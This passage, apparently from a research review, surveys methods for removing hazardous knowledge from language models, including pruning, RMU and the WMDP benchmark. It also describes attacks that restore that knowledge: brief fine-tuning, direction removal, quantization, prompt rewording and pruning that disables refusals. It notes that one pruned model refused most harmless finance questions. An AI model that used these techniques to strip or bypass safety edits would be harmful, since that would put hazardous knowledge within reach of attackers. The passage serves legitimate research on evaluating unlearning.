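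Deletion has similar effects in larger models. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), Orgad, Wei and colleagues pruned weights that suppressed harmful answers in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 100% to 4%, and it answered them fluently. In *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025), removing a few influential neurons from one MLP layer improved performance on unfamiliar kinds of data. A developer who deletes weights to remove one capability should therefore check whether the deletion has enabled another.

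### Pruning larger models

Most of the models above are small or old by current standards. Orgad and colleagues pruned models of 8 to 32 billion weights, mainly to make them less able to produce harmful answers. They used the gradient to estimate how much setting each weight to zero would reduce the likelihood of a harmful answer. They then deleted the highest-ranked weights, except those that also mattered for harmless tasks. Deleting about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights was enough to reduce harmful answers. Even after the researchers disabled refusals and supplied the opening words of a harmful answer, this pruning could lower a harmfulness score by 82% to 95% in the three main models, with little loss of accuracy on trivia questions.

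These results are more encouraging than the earlier ones, and harmful and harmless abilities separated more cleanly in larger models. But the pruning mainly impaired the models' ability to produce harmful answers. They could still explain why a request was harmful, and fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored the answers, though some had the right form but little usable content. The researchers could not separate factual knowledge from the rest of the model with the same method, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to prune away knowledge of pathogens.

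*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) reports a similar result with another pruning method. Pruning raised the refusal rate on a set of harmful prompts from 55.7% to 93.2%, but the model still processed the prompts almost exactly as before. It mainly became less likely to begin an unsafe reply.

Standard benchmarks can also miss the side effects of pruning. Orgad and colleagues' pruned version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept most of its benchmark performance but refused 70.1% of harmless questions about personal finance, up from 2.3%.

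Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, pruned far more heavily. Deleting the 10% or so of neurons most specific to mathematics or coding destroyed their models' specialised ability. In a separate test, they deleted the 35% of neurons least specific to the task. The share of problems solved by a coding model with seven billion weights fell from 85.4% to 43.3%, then rose to 68.3% after fine-tuning. The recovery was partial even though this model had kept its most specialised neurons, and the test doesn't show whether the models that lost those neurons could recover.

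Some of the lost performance may have little to do with the subject. Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026) found in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* that pruning damages instruction-following before it damages knowledge or reasoning. They concluded that much of the measured loss is probably a general failure to respond coherently. One of Siam and colleagues' mathematics models still got 68.7% of its answers right after losing 30% of its neurons, but nearly all its responses ended in repetition or failed to stop, so a stricter grader could have scored it near zero.

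### Retraining that targets the deleted facts

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, ran the retraining test that Pochinkov and Schoots had not run. They removed facts about invented authors from Llama-3.2-1B and then retrained it for one epoch. They also tested their own method, Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP), which deletes individual weights instead of whole neurons. The table shows extraction strength, which measures how much of an answer the model can complete by itself. A value of 0.75 means the model needs roughly the first quarter of the answer to reproduce the rest exactly.

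| Model | Before retraining | Retrained on other data | Retrained on other data and the removed facts | General ability before retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never taught the facts | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.071 | 0.596 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.742 | 0.561 |
| Selective pruning | 0.124 | 0.171 | 0.237 | 0.486 |
| FRP, strongest version | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.104 | 0.384 |

Both pruning methods withstood retraining much better than RMU, but they reduced general ability more. The retraining was too brief to teach the facts to the model that had never been taught them, so we can't tell from these numbers how FRP would hold up against a longer attempt. The selectively pruned model's rise to 0.237 suggests that some information about the authors had survived.

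On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, FRP lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge from 58.3% to 42.9%, still well above the 25% expected from guessing. Retraining on other data did not raise that accuracy again, but the pruning had also lowered the model's general knowledge score from 78.8% to 66.8%.

Chen and colleagues explain the resistance through the way training updates a weight. Suppose a weight *W* multiplies an input *x* to contribute to an output *y*. The gradient, which determines how training changes the weight, is

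∂*L*/∂*W* = (∂*L*/∂*y*) · *x*,

where *L* is the training loss. If *x* is close to zero on ordinary text and large only on text about the invented authors, then training on ordinary text hardly moves the weight, and a zero there stays near zero. Training on the removed facts makes *x* large again, so the weight can grow back. The protection is therefore weakest against an attacker who has examples of what the developer removed.

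### What zeroed weights establish

Anyone with the model file can verify that particular weights are zero. If a developer has zeroed all the weights into and out of an MLP neuron, ordinary fine-tuning usually can't revive it. The neuron outputs zero, so its outgoing weights receive no gradient, and because those weights are zero, no gradient reaches the incoming ones. An attacker can revive the neuron by replacing the zeros with small random numbers before training. Often the attacker doesn't need to, because other neurons can learn the same function, as they did in DistilBERT.

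We can't tell from the zeros whether the rest of the network already computes the function, or how easily it could learn to. One test is to retrain the model alongside one that was never taught the function. *Lost but not erased* (2026) applied this test to speech models. A model trained on German and then switched entirely to French later relearned German faster than models that had never been trained on it. Most of that advantage depended on the earliest layers, and it shrank the most when the researchers replaced them with those of a model never trained on German. Replacing these layers removed much of the stored trace, but the model could still learn German from new examples.

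## Unlearning hazardous knowledge as scored by the WMDP benchmark

Pruning leaves zeros that an outsider can check, but most unlearning methods adjust the weights through further training, so the evidence for removal comes almost entirely from test scores. The usual test for dangerous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced both the test and RMU, the unlearning method that Chen and colleagues later compared with pruning. RMU lowers WMDP scores almost to chance with little loss elsewhere, but other researchers have since found several ways to raise them again.

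### What the questions measure

WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, starting from accounts of how someone might carry out an attack, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The work cost more than $200,000.

Publishing truly dangerous questions would help attackers, so the WMDP team wrote questions about knowledge that is closely related to hazardous knowledge or leads up to it. Some cybersecurity questions, for example, concern the uses of well-known hacking tools. The team also withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This is some evidence that scores on the public questions reflect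 more hazardous knowledge, although both sets were written through the same process.

The tester takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest logit as the model's answer. Every question gets an answer this way, so a model with none of the relevant knowledge should score about 25%. On 1,273 questions, random guessing would score between roughly 22.6% and 27.4% 95% of the time.

### How RMU works

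RMU stands for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. It acts on a model's activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes for each token as text passes through its layers. The procedure has four steps:

1. Copy the model and freeze the copy. Choose a fairly early layer and draw a random direction **u** of length one, which stays the same throughout.
2. Run the model on a passage from the forget set, which contains biology papers and hacking-related text from GitHub. Measure how far each token's activation *h* at the chosen layer lies from *c***u**, a point at distance *c* in the random direction.
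3. Run both models on a passage from the retain set, which is Wikipedia text. Measure how far each activation has drifted from *h*₀, the frozen copy's activation for the same token.
4. Adjust weights in the chosen layer and the two before it to shrink both distances, then repeat with new passages.

The training loss is

*L* = mean over forget tokens of ‖*h* − *c***u**‖² + α · mean over retain tokens of ‖*h* − *h*₀‖²,

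where α sets the weight given to preserving ordinary text. Suppose activations had only two numbers and the target *c***u** was (6, 8). A forget token with activation (2, 5) has a squared distance of 4² + 3² = 25, and training pushes it towards the target. If a retain token has drifted from (1, 3) to (1.1, 3), its squared distance is only 0.01. But with α at 1,200, the value for Zephyr, that small drift adds 12 to the loss. Training therefore disturbs hazardous text heavily and holds ordinary text nearly still.

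Li and colleagues had first steered activations towards a direction meant to represent a novice's knowledge. They then found that the direction made no difference and the effect came from making the activations larger, which seems to leave later layers unable to process them. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe this in *Beyond forgetting* as flooding the residual stream with noise. They edited Zephyr with a variant of RMU that shifts activations along a chosen direction. A random direction lowered WMDP accuracy from 54.4% to 25.6%. A direction associated with truthfulness lowered it to 28.2% and raised the model's score on a test of truthfulness.

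The procedure does not locate the weights that hold a fact, and its loss depends only on the resulting activations, so there was reason from the start to expect it to suppress knowledge rather than remove it. Li and colleagues acknowledged this, writing that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", since it changes only three layers.

### Scores before and after

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open models. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

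| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

The edited models still scored slightly better than chance. Unlearning also did some damage to neighbouring subjects that the MMLU averages don't show. Yi-34B fell from 57.2% to 22.3% on MMLU's virology questions and from 84% to 46% on computer security, and both subjects have many harmless uses. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were less sure that the benefit would outweigh such damage.

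They also tested whether the knowledge was still accessible. Simple classifiers trained to read the right answers from the model's activations did only slightly better than chance. They then ran an automated search for a string of text that would make Yi-34B answer a hazardous question. On the original model, the search succeeded in fewer than 50 steps. On the edited model, it had produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours, though they tried just one question from each subject.

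An RMU-edited model recovered its score after fine-tuning on the cybersecurity forget set. The WMDP paper considered this outside the threat it was addressing, because a company that keeps its weights private can apply unlearning last, after any fine-tuning by customers. It therefore made a weaker claim for open-weight models, saying that RMU would stop people from misusing a model "out of the box".

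Researchers still use these scores to compare new methods. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports that, on two models, its method led to lower WMDP accuracy than RMU in both biology and cybersecurity, and slightly higher MMLU accuracy.

### Rephrased questions and ordinary web text

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tried prompts that any user could write. They turned questions into poems, replaced technical terms with everyday words, translated the questions, or put five solved questions from another subject before them. They tested RMU and LLMU on Zephyr and Llama-3-8B. LLMU is an earlier method that trains a model to predict the forget text badly.

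Some scores rose more than tenfold, but the size of these increases is misleading. Doshi and Stickland counted a missing answer as wrong, so their scores can fall far below 25%:

accuracy = share of questions answered × accuracy when answering.

The largest proportional increase was in the cybersecurity score of the LLMU version of Llama, which rose from 1.0% to 17.8% when the questions were translated into Farsi. Guessing on every question would have scored higher. The reported figures imply that the model answered about 2% of the questions in English and 38% in Farsi, and that about half of its answers were right in each language. The unedited Llama was right 47% of the time. So the unlearned model apparently still had the knowledge and mostly failed to give an answer, although its accuracy in English is based on only about 40 questions. The same model's biology score rose from 3.0% to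 37.4% in Hindi, which is well above chance.

RMU held up better. Zephyr's biology score doubled from 14.6% to 29.3% in Hindi, but only because the model answered 91% of the questions instead of 37%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 39% to 32%. These prompts revealed little knowledge that the English questions had not.

Training on ordinary web pages had a much larger effect. It brought all four edited models to within one percentage point of their original WMDP scores, or above them, in both biology and cybersecurity. Each run took about 20 minutes on one data-centre graphics card. Some of those pages may have contained relevant facts, but a run that short could hardly have retaught the models most of what they had known.

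### Ten harmless examples

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, made this argument more strictly. They assumed full access to the weights and chose attacks that could teach the model little or nothing, so any knowledge they recovered must have been there already. They attacked the public RMU version of Zephyr and two versions they had trained themselves. One used negative preference optimization (NPO), which makes unwanted answers less likely. The other used ordinary safety training to teach the model to refuse hazardous questions. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. The original model scored 64.4% on them.

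| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Adding a specially chosen text before each question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Deleting a small share of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Removing one direction from each layer's output | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |

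Before any attack, the model that had only learned to refuse scored lowest of the three. A chance-level score therefore can't show whether a model has unlearned the knowledge or only learned to refuse, even though the scoring forces it to choose a letter.

Fine-tuning on ten retain-set examples, which contained none of the tested knowledge, led the RMU model to answer about 400 more questions correctly, more answers than ten examples could contain. The same examples also helped the NPO model more than five hazardous examples did, which would be surprising if the fine-tuning worked by teaching facts. MMLU accuracy fell by less than two points.

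Removing directions requires no training. Łucki and colleagues compared the original and edited models' activations on hazardous questions and took the average difference at each layer as the direction that unlearning had added. They then subtracted that component from the edited model's activations whenever it ran. One direction per layer is far too little to contain the answers to hundreds of questions, so the RMU model's return to its original score is the best evidence here that RMU had left the knowledge in the weights.

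The pruning attack also removed weights, choosing those that mattered for hazardous text but not for general knowledge. Deleting 0.9% of the RMU model's weights this way raised its score from 29.9% to 54.0%. As in Jain and colleagues' experiments with counting letters, some of the weights that looked specific to the subject were suppressing it.

Two results favour unlearning over refusal training. When Łucki and colleagues read off the answers favoured at intermediate layers, the refusal-trained model scored much better than chance, but the RMU model never did. An auditor who used only that test would have passed the RMU model. NPO resisted most of the attacks better than the other two methods, but it reduced MMLU accuracy from 58.1% to 52.1%. Later researchers have trained models to resist relearning. Others have devised a stricter test that retrains a model on some of the removed facts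 and asks about the rest.

### Rounding and unlikely answers

The rounding that weakened Proud and Fram's edits is a mild form of quantization, which compresses a model by storing its weights in fewer bits. Coarser rounding can nearly undo an edit. In one example from *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), quantization raised the share of knowledge that an unlearned model retained, out of what it was meant to forget, to about 89%.

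Quantization can undo unlearning because unlearning methods change each weight very little to preserve the model's other abilities. For example, if unlearning changes a weight from 0.31 to 0.33 and quantization rounds to the nearest tenth, both values become 0.3 and the edit disappears. This can happen without an attack, since many people quantize models just to run them on cheaper hardware.

A small independent replication in 2026 used facts about invented authors, so it could compare the unlearned model with one that had never been taught them. After RMU, Llama-3.1-8B gave the right answers an average probability of 0.067, below the never-taught model's 0.104. Rounding the weights to eight bits hardly changed this, but rounding them to four bits raised it to 0.649. Deleting the 20% of weights closest to zero raised it to 0.963, nearly the level before unlearning. With another unlearning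 method, which had changed the weights more, the probability reached only 0.210 at four bits.

Quantization does not always recover unlearned information. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, found that it recovered little private information, but that the model's output probabilities revealed a great deal. They trained a model to memorise the birth years, blood types, social insurance numbers and postcodes of 400 invented people, then used five unlearning methods to try to remove some of these people's details.

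Many such methods work by making the right answer less likely, and they can overshoot. A model that has never seen a person's postcode would not consistently rank its characters last. After one of the methods, the edited model did, and the researchers could recover up to 97% of the supposedly forgotten postcodes by taking the *least* likely letter or digit at each position. For the same reason, a multiple-choice score far below 25% suggests that the knowledge is still there.

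The experiment shows that an evaluator can miss stored information by looking only at the answers a model prefers, but it does not bear directly on WMDP. The model had memorised short codes with a fixed format, and the experiment did not include RMU. Recovering a postcode this way is also much easier than recovering an explanation, because an auditor knows in advance that each character must be a letter or a digit.

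### When nothing comes back

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, found that a model that does not recover the removed knowledge may be broken rather than successfully unlearned. They applied 12 unlearning methods to several models and examined how each edit changed the model's response to three kinds of text: the forget set, harmless text on neighbouring subjects, and general text.

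Their main measure starts from the gradient of the model's prediction error. For weight *i* and a set of texts,

*F*ᵢ = average of (∂*L*/∂θᵢ)²,

where θᵢ is the weight and *L* is the error on one text. A large *F*ᵢ means that predictions on those texts are sensitive to that weight. Ataee and Triantafillou computed these values before and after unlearning and expressed the overall change as a percentage:

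shift = 100 × ‖*F*(before) − *F*(after)‖ / ‖*F*(before)‖.

A targeted edit should cause a large shift on the forget set and a small one on other text. In Llama-3.1-8B, RMU caused a shift of only 0.24% on general text, but its shift on harmless neighbouring text (6.04%) was almost as large as on the hazardous forget set (7.05%). Gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the forget set badly, caused shifts of 4.17% on the forget set, 6.86% on neighbouring text and 15.26% on general text, where perplexity rose about a thousandfold.

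The researchers then fine-tuned the edited Llama models on 50 documents from the forget set. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on the WMDP questions. Three versions whose general abilities were severely damaged, including the one made by gradient ascent, regained between 0 and 1.2 points. These three would have ranked best if the models were judged only by resistance to relearning.

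Like the over-pruned Morse model, a model too damaged to follow a four-option question scores at chance whether or not the knowledge survives, and 50 documents may be too few to repair the damage. Three other edits in the experiment also showed almost no recovery, but because they had changed so little that there was nothing to regain.

A model badly damaged by unlearning can still contain the hazardous knowledge. In August 2026 an independent researcher tested six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by training them on arithmetic word problems. Before this training, one of them scored 26.4% on WMDP's biology questions and 24.9% on MMLU, both close to the 25% expected from guessing. Afterward it scored 54.1% and 54.7%. Arithmetic problems don't teach biology, so the most likely explanation is that unlearning had damaged the model's ability to use its knowledge in general, including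 biology, and the training repaired some of that damage.

Ataee and Triantafillou used a single, deliberately small attack, and they expect a stronger one to recover more from every model. Their measure also can't prove removal, because a changed gradient might come from deletion, suppression or the use of a different route. They present the measure as a way to choose which models need further tests.

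### The right letter without the right reasons

A recovered score can be as misleading as a lowered one. The researcher who ran the arithmetic test also tried removing directions from the edited Llama models, much as Łucki and colleagues had done with Zephyr. This raised the biology score of an RMU version from 28.0% to 53.9%. The researcher then read the explanations the model wrote for questions whose answers had changed. Only 40% of the explanations supported the right answer, compared with 47% for a related version of RMU. The rest contradicted the chosen answer, gave it no support or made no sense.

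Guessing would account for part of this score. If a model can answer a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, its score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 53.9% implies that it can answer about 38% of the questions and gets another 15% right by luck, so nearly three in ten of its right answers would be lucky guesses.

The unlearning itself also contributed. Even on questions the two edited models had answered correctly all along, only 63% and 60% of their explanations were sound, whereas the original model's explanations were contradictory about 7% of the time. The percentages are consistent with about 30 explanations per group, so the estimates are rough.

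Łucki and colleagues similarly found that adding certain texts before each question could make the RMU model respond normally on hazardous topics again, but its replies were often wrong and overconfident.

These findings weaken the claim that the capability had fully returned more than the claim that the knowledge was still stored. A model can't raise its score from 28% to 54% on more than a thousand questions by luck, so information about the answers must have survived even where the model could not explain them. But an attacker needs usable explanations, so a recovered WMDP score overstates how much the attack helps them.

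### From quiz questions to dangerous work

Li and colleagues argued that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to assist an attack, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. Inferring ignorance from a low score is reasonable for an unedited model, because ignorance is the most likely reason for its low score. The inference is much weaker after training has lowered a model's score. The Zephyr model with refusal training, for example, scored 27.9% although its knowledge was largely intact.

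The benchmark is also close to RMU's training data, since the biology forget set includes the papers that the question writers used. Li and colleagues did not train on the questions themselves, but a low score is still weaker evidence about hazardous knowledge from other sources.

WMDP tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, which leave out much of what dangerous work requires. Someone trying to make a pathogen would also need materials, equipment and practical skill, and would have to recover from failed experiments. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that automation may loosen these constraints and that some knowledge helps people get around them. The benchmark includes some questions about laboratory troubleshooting, but choosing among four options is much easier than finding out why an experiment failed.

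The omission can also make a model look safer than it is. A user can paste a scientific paper into the prompt, like the Morse table, and ask the model to reason from it. WMDP tests what a model remembers, so a model could score 25% and still be very useful to someone who supplies the facts. This matters more as models get better at reasoning. Strong models could already recall most of the facts when the benchmark appeared, with GPT-4 scoring 82.2% on the biology questions.

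The value of a chance-level score therefore depends on who will have access to the model. If a company keeps the weights private, the score is modest evidence that ordinary users won't easily get hazardous facts from the model, provided that the company tested the version it serves and that the edit left general knowledge intact. Doshi and Stickland recovered little from RMU with the prompts they tried. If the company releases the weights, the same score is almost no evidence of what a capable user could recover.

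## A test that retrains the model on some of the removed facts

When an unlearned model regains its score after retraining, either the knowledge was still in the weights or the retraining taught it again. Łucki and colleagues ruled out the second explanation by using very few examples or harmless ones, which also limited the strength of their attack. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained a model on hundreds of the removed facts without teaching it the answers to the test.

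The speed of relearning does not by itself show whether the facts were removed. No fixed number of training steps separates recovering facts the model still stores from learning them anew, and for facts learned in pretraining, developers rarely have a comparison model that was not trained on them. Relearning may also be slow only because the model was made resistant to fine-tuning.

### Full removal as zero mutual information

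Deeb and Roger define full removal with an example. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. In an imagined second world, it was founded in 1949 and every book and web page gives that date. A developer trains one model in each world and applies the same unlearning method to both. If the method fully removes the fact, nobody can tell from the weights which world a model came from. The two sets of weights may still differ because training involves chance, but not in any way that depends on the date.

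In symbols, an unlearning process *U* fully removes the fact if and only if

*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0,

where *Y* is the answer to the question, θ is the weights before unlearning and *U*(θ) is the weights afterwards. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the two dates are equally likely, an observer starts with one bit of uncertainty. An observer who can do no better than toss a coin after studying the weights has learned zero bits. If the observer could name the right world 90% of the time, the weights would carry at least 0.53 bits about the date.

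The definition counts every trace of the answer, even one that makes the model answer wrongly. A model that consistently ranks the correct date, 1948, last still holds the date, just as Hu and colleagues' models still held the postcodes. Deeb and Roger accept that this is stricter than safety requires, since knowledge that is hard enough to reach might also be safe. They apply the definition only to facts that are practically impossible to guess, because general knowledge alone can rule out some wrong answers, such as that the organisation was founded a million years ago.

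Nobody can compute this quantity for a real language model, because that would take many models trained in worlds with different histories. Deeb and Roger therefore estimate it by attacking a single model.

### Two groups of independent facts

The test needs a list of facts where knowing some does not help anyone guess the others. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 does not help anyone date the release of Pac-Man. The developer applies unlearning to all the facts and then splits them at random into two groups, T and V. An attacker retrains the model on T and tests it on V.

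Unlearning targeted both T and V, so training the model to answer questions from T may undo whatever was hiding V. T contains no information about V, so if the model now answers the questions from V, the answers must already have been in its weights before the retraining. Deeb and Roger call this attack Retraining on T, or RTT.

They built four sets of multiple-choice questions:

| Dataset | Content | How the facts are kept independent | Retain set |
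|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major events in the 20th century | Separate events | Educational web text |
| MMLU | General knowledge, sorted into ten broad categories | Whole categories go into T or V | The five categories not used for T or V |
| WMDP-Deduped | 785 of WMDP's 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions | Near-duplicates and questions that test a skill are left out | Educational web text |
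| Random Birthdays | Invented people and their birth years | Names and years are random | Some of the MMLU categories |

Models learn the first three kinds of fact in pretraining, but Deeb and Roger had to add the birthdays by fine-tuning. Each dataset had five splits of 157 questions. They used four (628 questions) as T and one as V.

Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods. One was RMU. Another, gradient difference, trains the model to predict the forget set badly and the retain set well, by minimising

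*L* = −*L*(forget) + α · *L*(retain).

The third method trained the model on false statements, one for each wrong option of a question. All three methods used plain sentences, while the retraining and the tests used multiple-choice questions, so a method could not succeed just by disrupting one question format. For the main results, Deeb and Roger kept only edits that reduced accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%.

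### Recovery of pretrained facts

Deeb and Roger summarise each result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after RTT / accuracy on V of the original model after RTT.

The original model gets the same retraining because practice with the question format could raise its score too. If the unlearned model reaches 62% and the original reaches 70%, the recovery rate is 62/70, or 0.89.

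The recovery rate for facts learned in pretraining was at least 88% with every method. RTT also restored most of the lost accuracy in the RMU version of Zephyr that Li and colleagues had released. It even worked on a model treated with RepNoise, a method designed to withstand harmful fine-tuning, although this took a wider search over training settings.

Deeb and Roger tested whether the methods failed because they had to protect the model's other abilities. They made RMU stronger on the Years dataset. Even when accuracy on the retain set had fallen to 25%, retraining brought accuracy on the supposedly forgotten dates back to a high level.

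Retraining a badly damaged model may simply repair it, as retraining on arithmetic problems seems to have done for one unlearned Llama model. When Ataee and Triantafillou retrained a version of Zephyr that gradient ascent had ruined, its general accuracy rose from 26% to 55% and its WMDP accuracy rose by about 17 percentage points. Such repair is less of a problem in Deeb and Roger's test because T does not contain the answers to V. Apart from lucky guesses, a repaired model can answer V correctly only from what it already stored.

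### Subtracting the lucky guesses

The recovery rate counts lucky guesses as recovered knowledge. A fairer measure subtracts the chance level of 25 points from both scores before dividing. In the example above, that gives (62 − 25)/(70 − 25) = 37/45, or 0.82 instead of 0.89.

The correction is larger when the original model's score was lower. If the original scored 50%, a recovery rate of 0.88 would mean that the unlearned model scored 44%, and the corrected figure would be 19/25, or 0.76. Most of the pretrained knowledge would have survived, but "at least 88%" overstates how much.

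Correcting for guessing has a much bigger effect on low recovery rates. On the Random Birthdays dataset, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods stayed below 35%. If the original model scored 98% on this dataset, as a fine-tuned model did in a related experiment, guessing alone would produce a recovery rate of 26%. A recovery rate of 35% would correspond to a score of 34.3%, and subtracting chance from both scores would reduce the recovery rate to (34.3 − 25)/(98 − 25), or about 13%.

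Even that corrected rate may be too high. Deeb and Roger ran RTT on a model that had never been taught the birthdays, and its best score was 31.2%. The excess over 25% probably reflects chance and reporting the best of many training settings. With 31.2% as the baseline, the corrected rate drops to about 0.05. Each score has a margin of error of up to 5.5 points, so the result is consistent with no recovery.

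### Why fine-tuned facts behaved differently

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that later training can easily reverse. If so, studies that teach a model invented facts and then remove them will make unlearning look more robust than it is for knowledge from pretraining. This concern applies to Chen and colleagues' pruning experiment, which removed facts about invented authors.

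The birthday result was also fragile. In an earlier version of the dataset, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and RTT recovered the information. After a reviewer asked about the duplicate names, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and the result reversed for gradient difference and for training on false statements. It isn't obvious why a few repeated names would matter so much, since a second, different birthday doesn't reveal the first.

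Other experiments show that a model can retain traces of fine-tuned facts it can no longer state. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), a model learned facts one after another until it could no longer answer questions about some of the earlier ones. Where it had learned from repeated statements, the forgotten facts kept about 69% of the increase in log-probability from the original training. When asked about a forgotten fact, the model usually gave the newest fact instead.

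*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reports an experiment closer to RTT. Models trained on invented biographies were fine-tuned only on new facts. Their recall of the old facts collapsed, then recovered as training on the same new facts continued, then declined again more slowly. The models could not have learned the old facts from the new ones, so the old facts must have stayed in the weights during the collapse. Both experiments concern ordinary forgetting rather than deliberate unlearning, so they do not contradict the low birthday figures. But they do make it risky to infer that a fact has been deleted because a model fails to recall it.

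A widely reported result from 2026 also concerns facts added by fine-tuning. eSecurity Planet, in *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026), reported that researchers from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts had recovered such facts in up to 84.3% of tests. The underlying paper, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), used no retraining. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on facts about fictional authors from the TOFU benchmark, then applied six unlearning methods. A second model wrote and refined prompts to draw out the facts, and a third, which had access to the facts, judged how much the answers revealed.

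The model that wrote the prompts had not been trained on the facts, so correct answers that nobody could guess are good evidence that the unlearned model still stored them. Some details about an invented author, such as a likely genre, are easier to guess than a random birth year. The "up to 84.3%" figure is the attacker's best result, not an estimate of how much a typical method leaves behind.

### A model known to be hiding facts

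If RTT doesn't recover the facts, they may be gone, or the attack may be too weak. To test how well the attack works, Deeb and Roger built a model in which they knew the facts had survived.

The researchers froze the second half of Llama's layers and fine-tuned the first half on the birthdays until accuracy reached 98%, so that the birthdays were stored there. Then they froze the first half and applied gradient difference to the second. Because the layers storing the birthdays could not change, unlearning could only block access to the birthdays. The retain set also consisted of random birthdays, so the model had to stop giving the birth years of particular people while still giving those of others. This should be harder to undo than a general tendency not to give birthdays.

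Hiding facts this way was difficult and took many attempts. The best version scored 35% on the hidden birthdays and 82% on the retained ones. RTT then quickly raised the score on the hidden birthdays to 83%, reversing about three-quarters of the drop caused by unlearning.

Given this result, RTT's failure on the ordinary birthday models may mean that gradient difference really removed those birthdays. If it had hidden them in a similar way, RTT would probably have recovered many of them. But the stress test covers only one artificial case, in which all the hiding was done by a single block of later layers. Deeb and Roger say it is unclear how well the result transfers to more natural cases.

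RTT works by removing something that T and V have in common. Deeb and Roger say it would probably fail, for example, on a model that hides each fact in a separate place, such as a different layer. Retraining on the date of Pac-Man's release might unblock that date but leave the king's accession hidden. An attacker with another technique might still recover the hidden fact.

*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) illustrates how much a test's result can depend on the chosen attack. In a small artificial network, a suppressed feature could remain behind a neuron's activation threshold, and restoring a single earlier value partly exposed it. The same repair could fail if the network's internal representation had been free to adapt. The paper does not establish that language models behave this way.

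A low score on V therefore shows only that this attack, with these settings, did not recover the facts. A high score does show that the model stored them, if the facts are independent.

### Facts that follow from other facts

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily that independence can fail, using an example from the Harry Potter novels, in which Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings. A model that has lost this fact can still infer it if it knows that Arthur Weasley is the father of both. If V included the question of whether Ron and Ginny are siblings, and T included the name of each one's father, retraining on T would let the model infer the answer, and the test would wrongly count it as stored knowledge.

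To see how many such routes exist, the researchers mapped the relations between characters and looked for supporting paths, which are chains of other facts that together imply a target fact. The 100 known facts with the most paths had 3,197 in Qwen3.5-27B and 2,794 in Gemma 4 31B, or about 30 per fact. A typical fact will have fewer.

They then scored how far unlearning had weakened the paths, from 0 for no change to 1 for every path broken. With one method on Gemma, removing only the target facts gave a score of 0.387. Removing all the supporting facts they had found raised it to 0.999, but the model then kept its original answer on only 20% of neighbouring questions, down from 93%. As a compromise, the team removed only enough supporting facts to break every path they had found, preferring those the model was less confident about. This gave a score of 0.583 and preserved 84% of the neighbouring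 answers.

The score depends on whether the model still knows the supporting facts, not on whether it combines them, so it shows only that a reconstruction is possible. That possibility is enough for Deeb and Roger's definition. If Ron and Ginny were not siblings, the novels would not give them the same parents, so the model's knowledge of their parents carries information about the answer. The mutual information therefore stays above zero even if a developer has perfectly removed the sibling fact.

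Deeb and Roger say that their test cannot evaluate the removal of a skill such as coding, because examples of a skill are too closely related to divide into independent groups. They discarded all the WMDP questions that ask which arguments make a short program return a certain value, because training a model on a few of them could teach it to solve the rest.

The filter was deliberately aggressive, and most of the questions it removed were probably independent. The remaining questions test recall. But a capability depends on many related pieces of knowledge, as Barez and colleagues argue, and the test has to leave those out.

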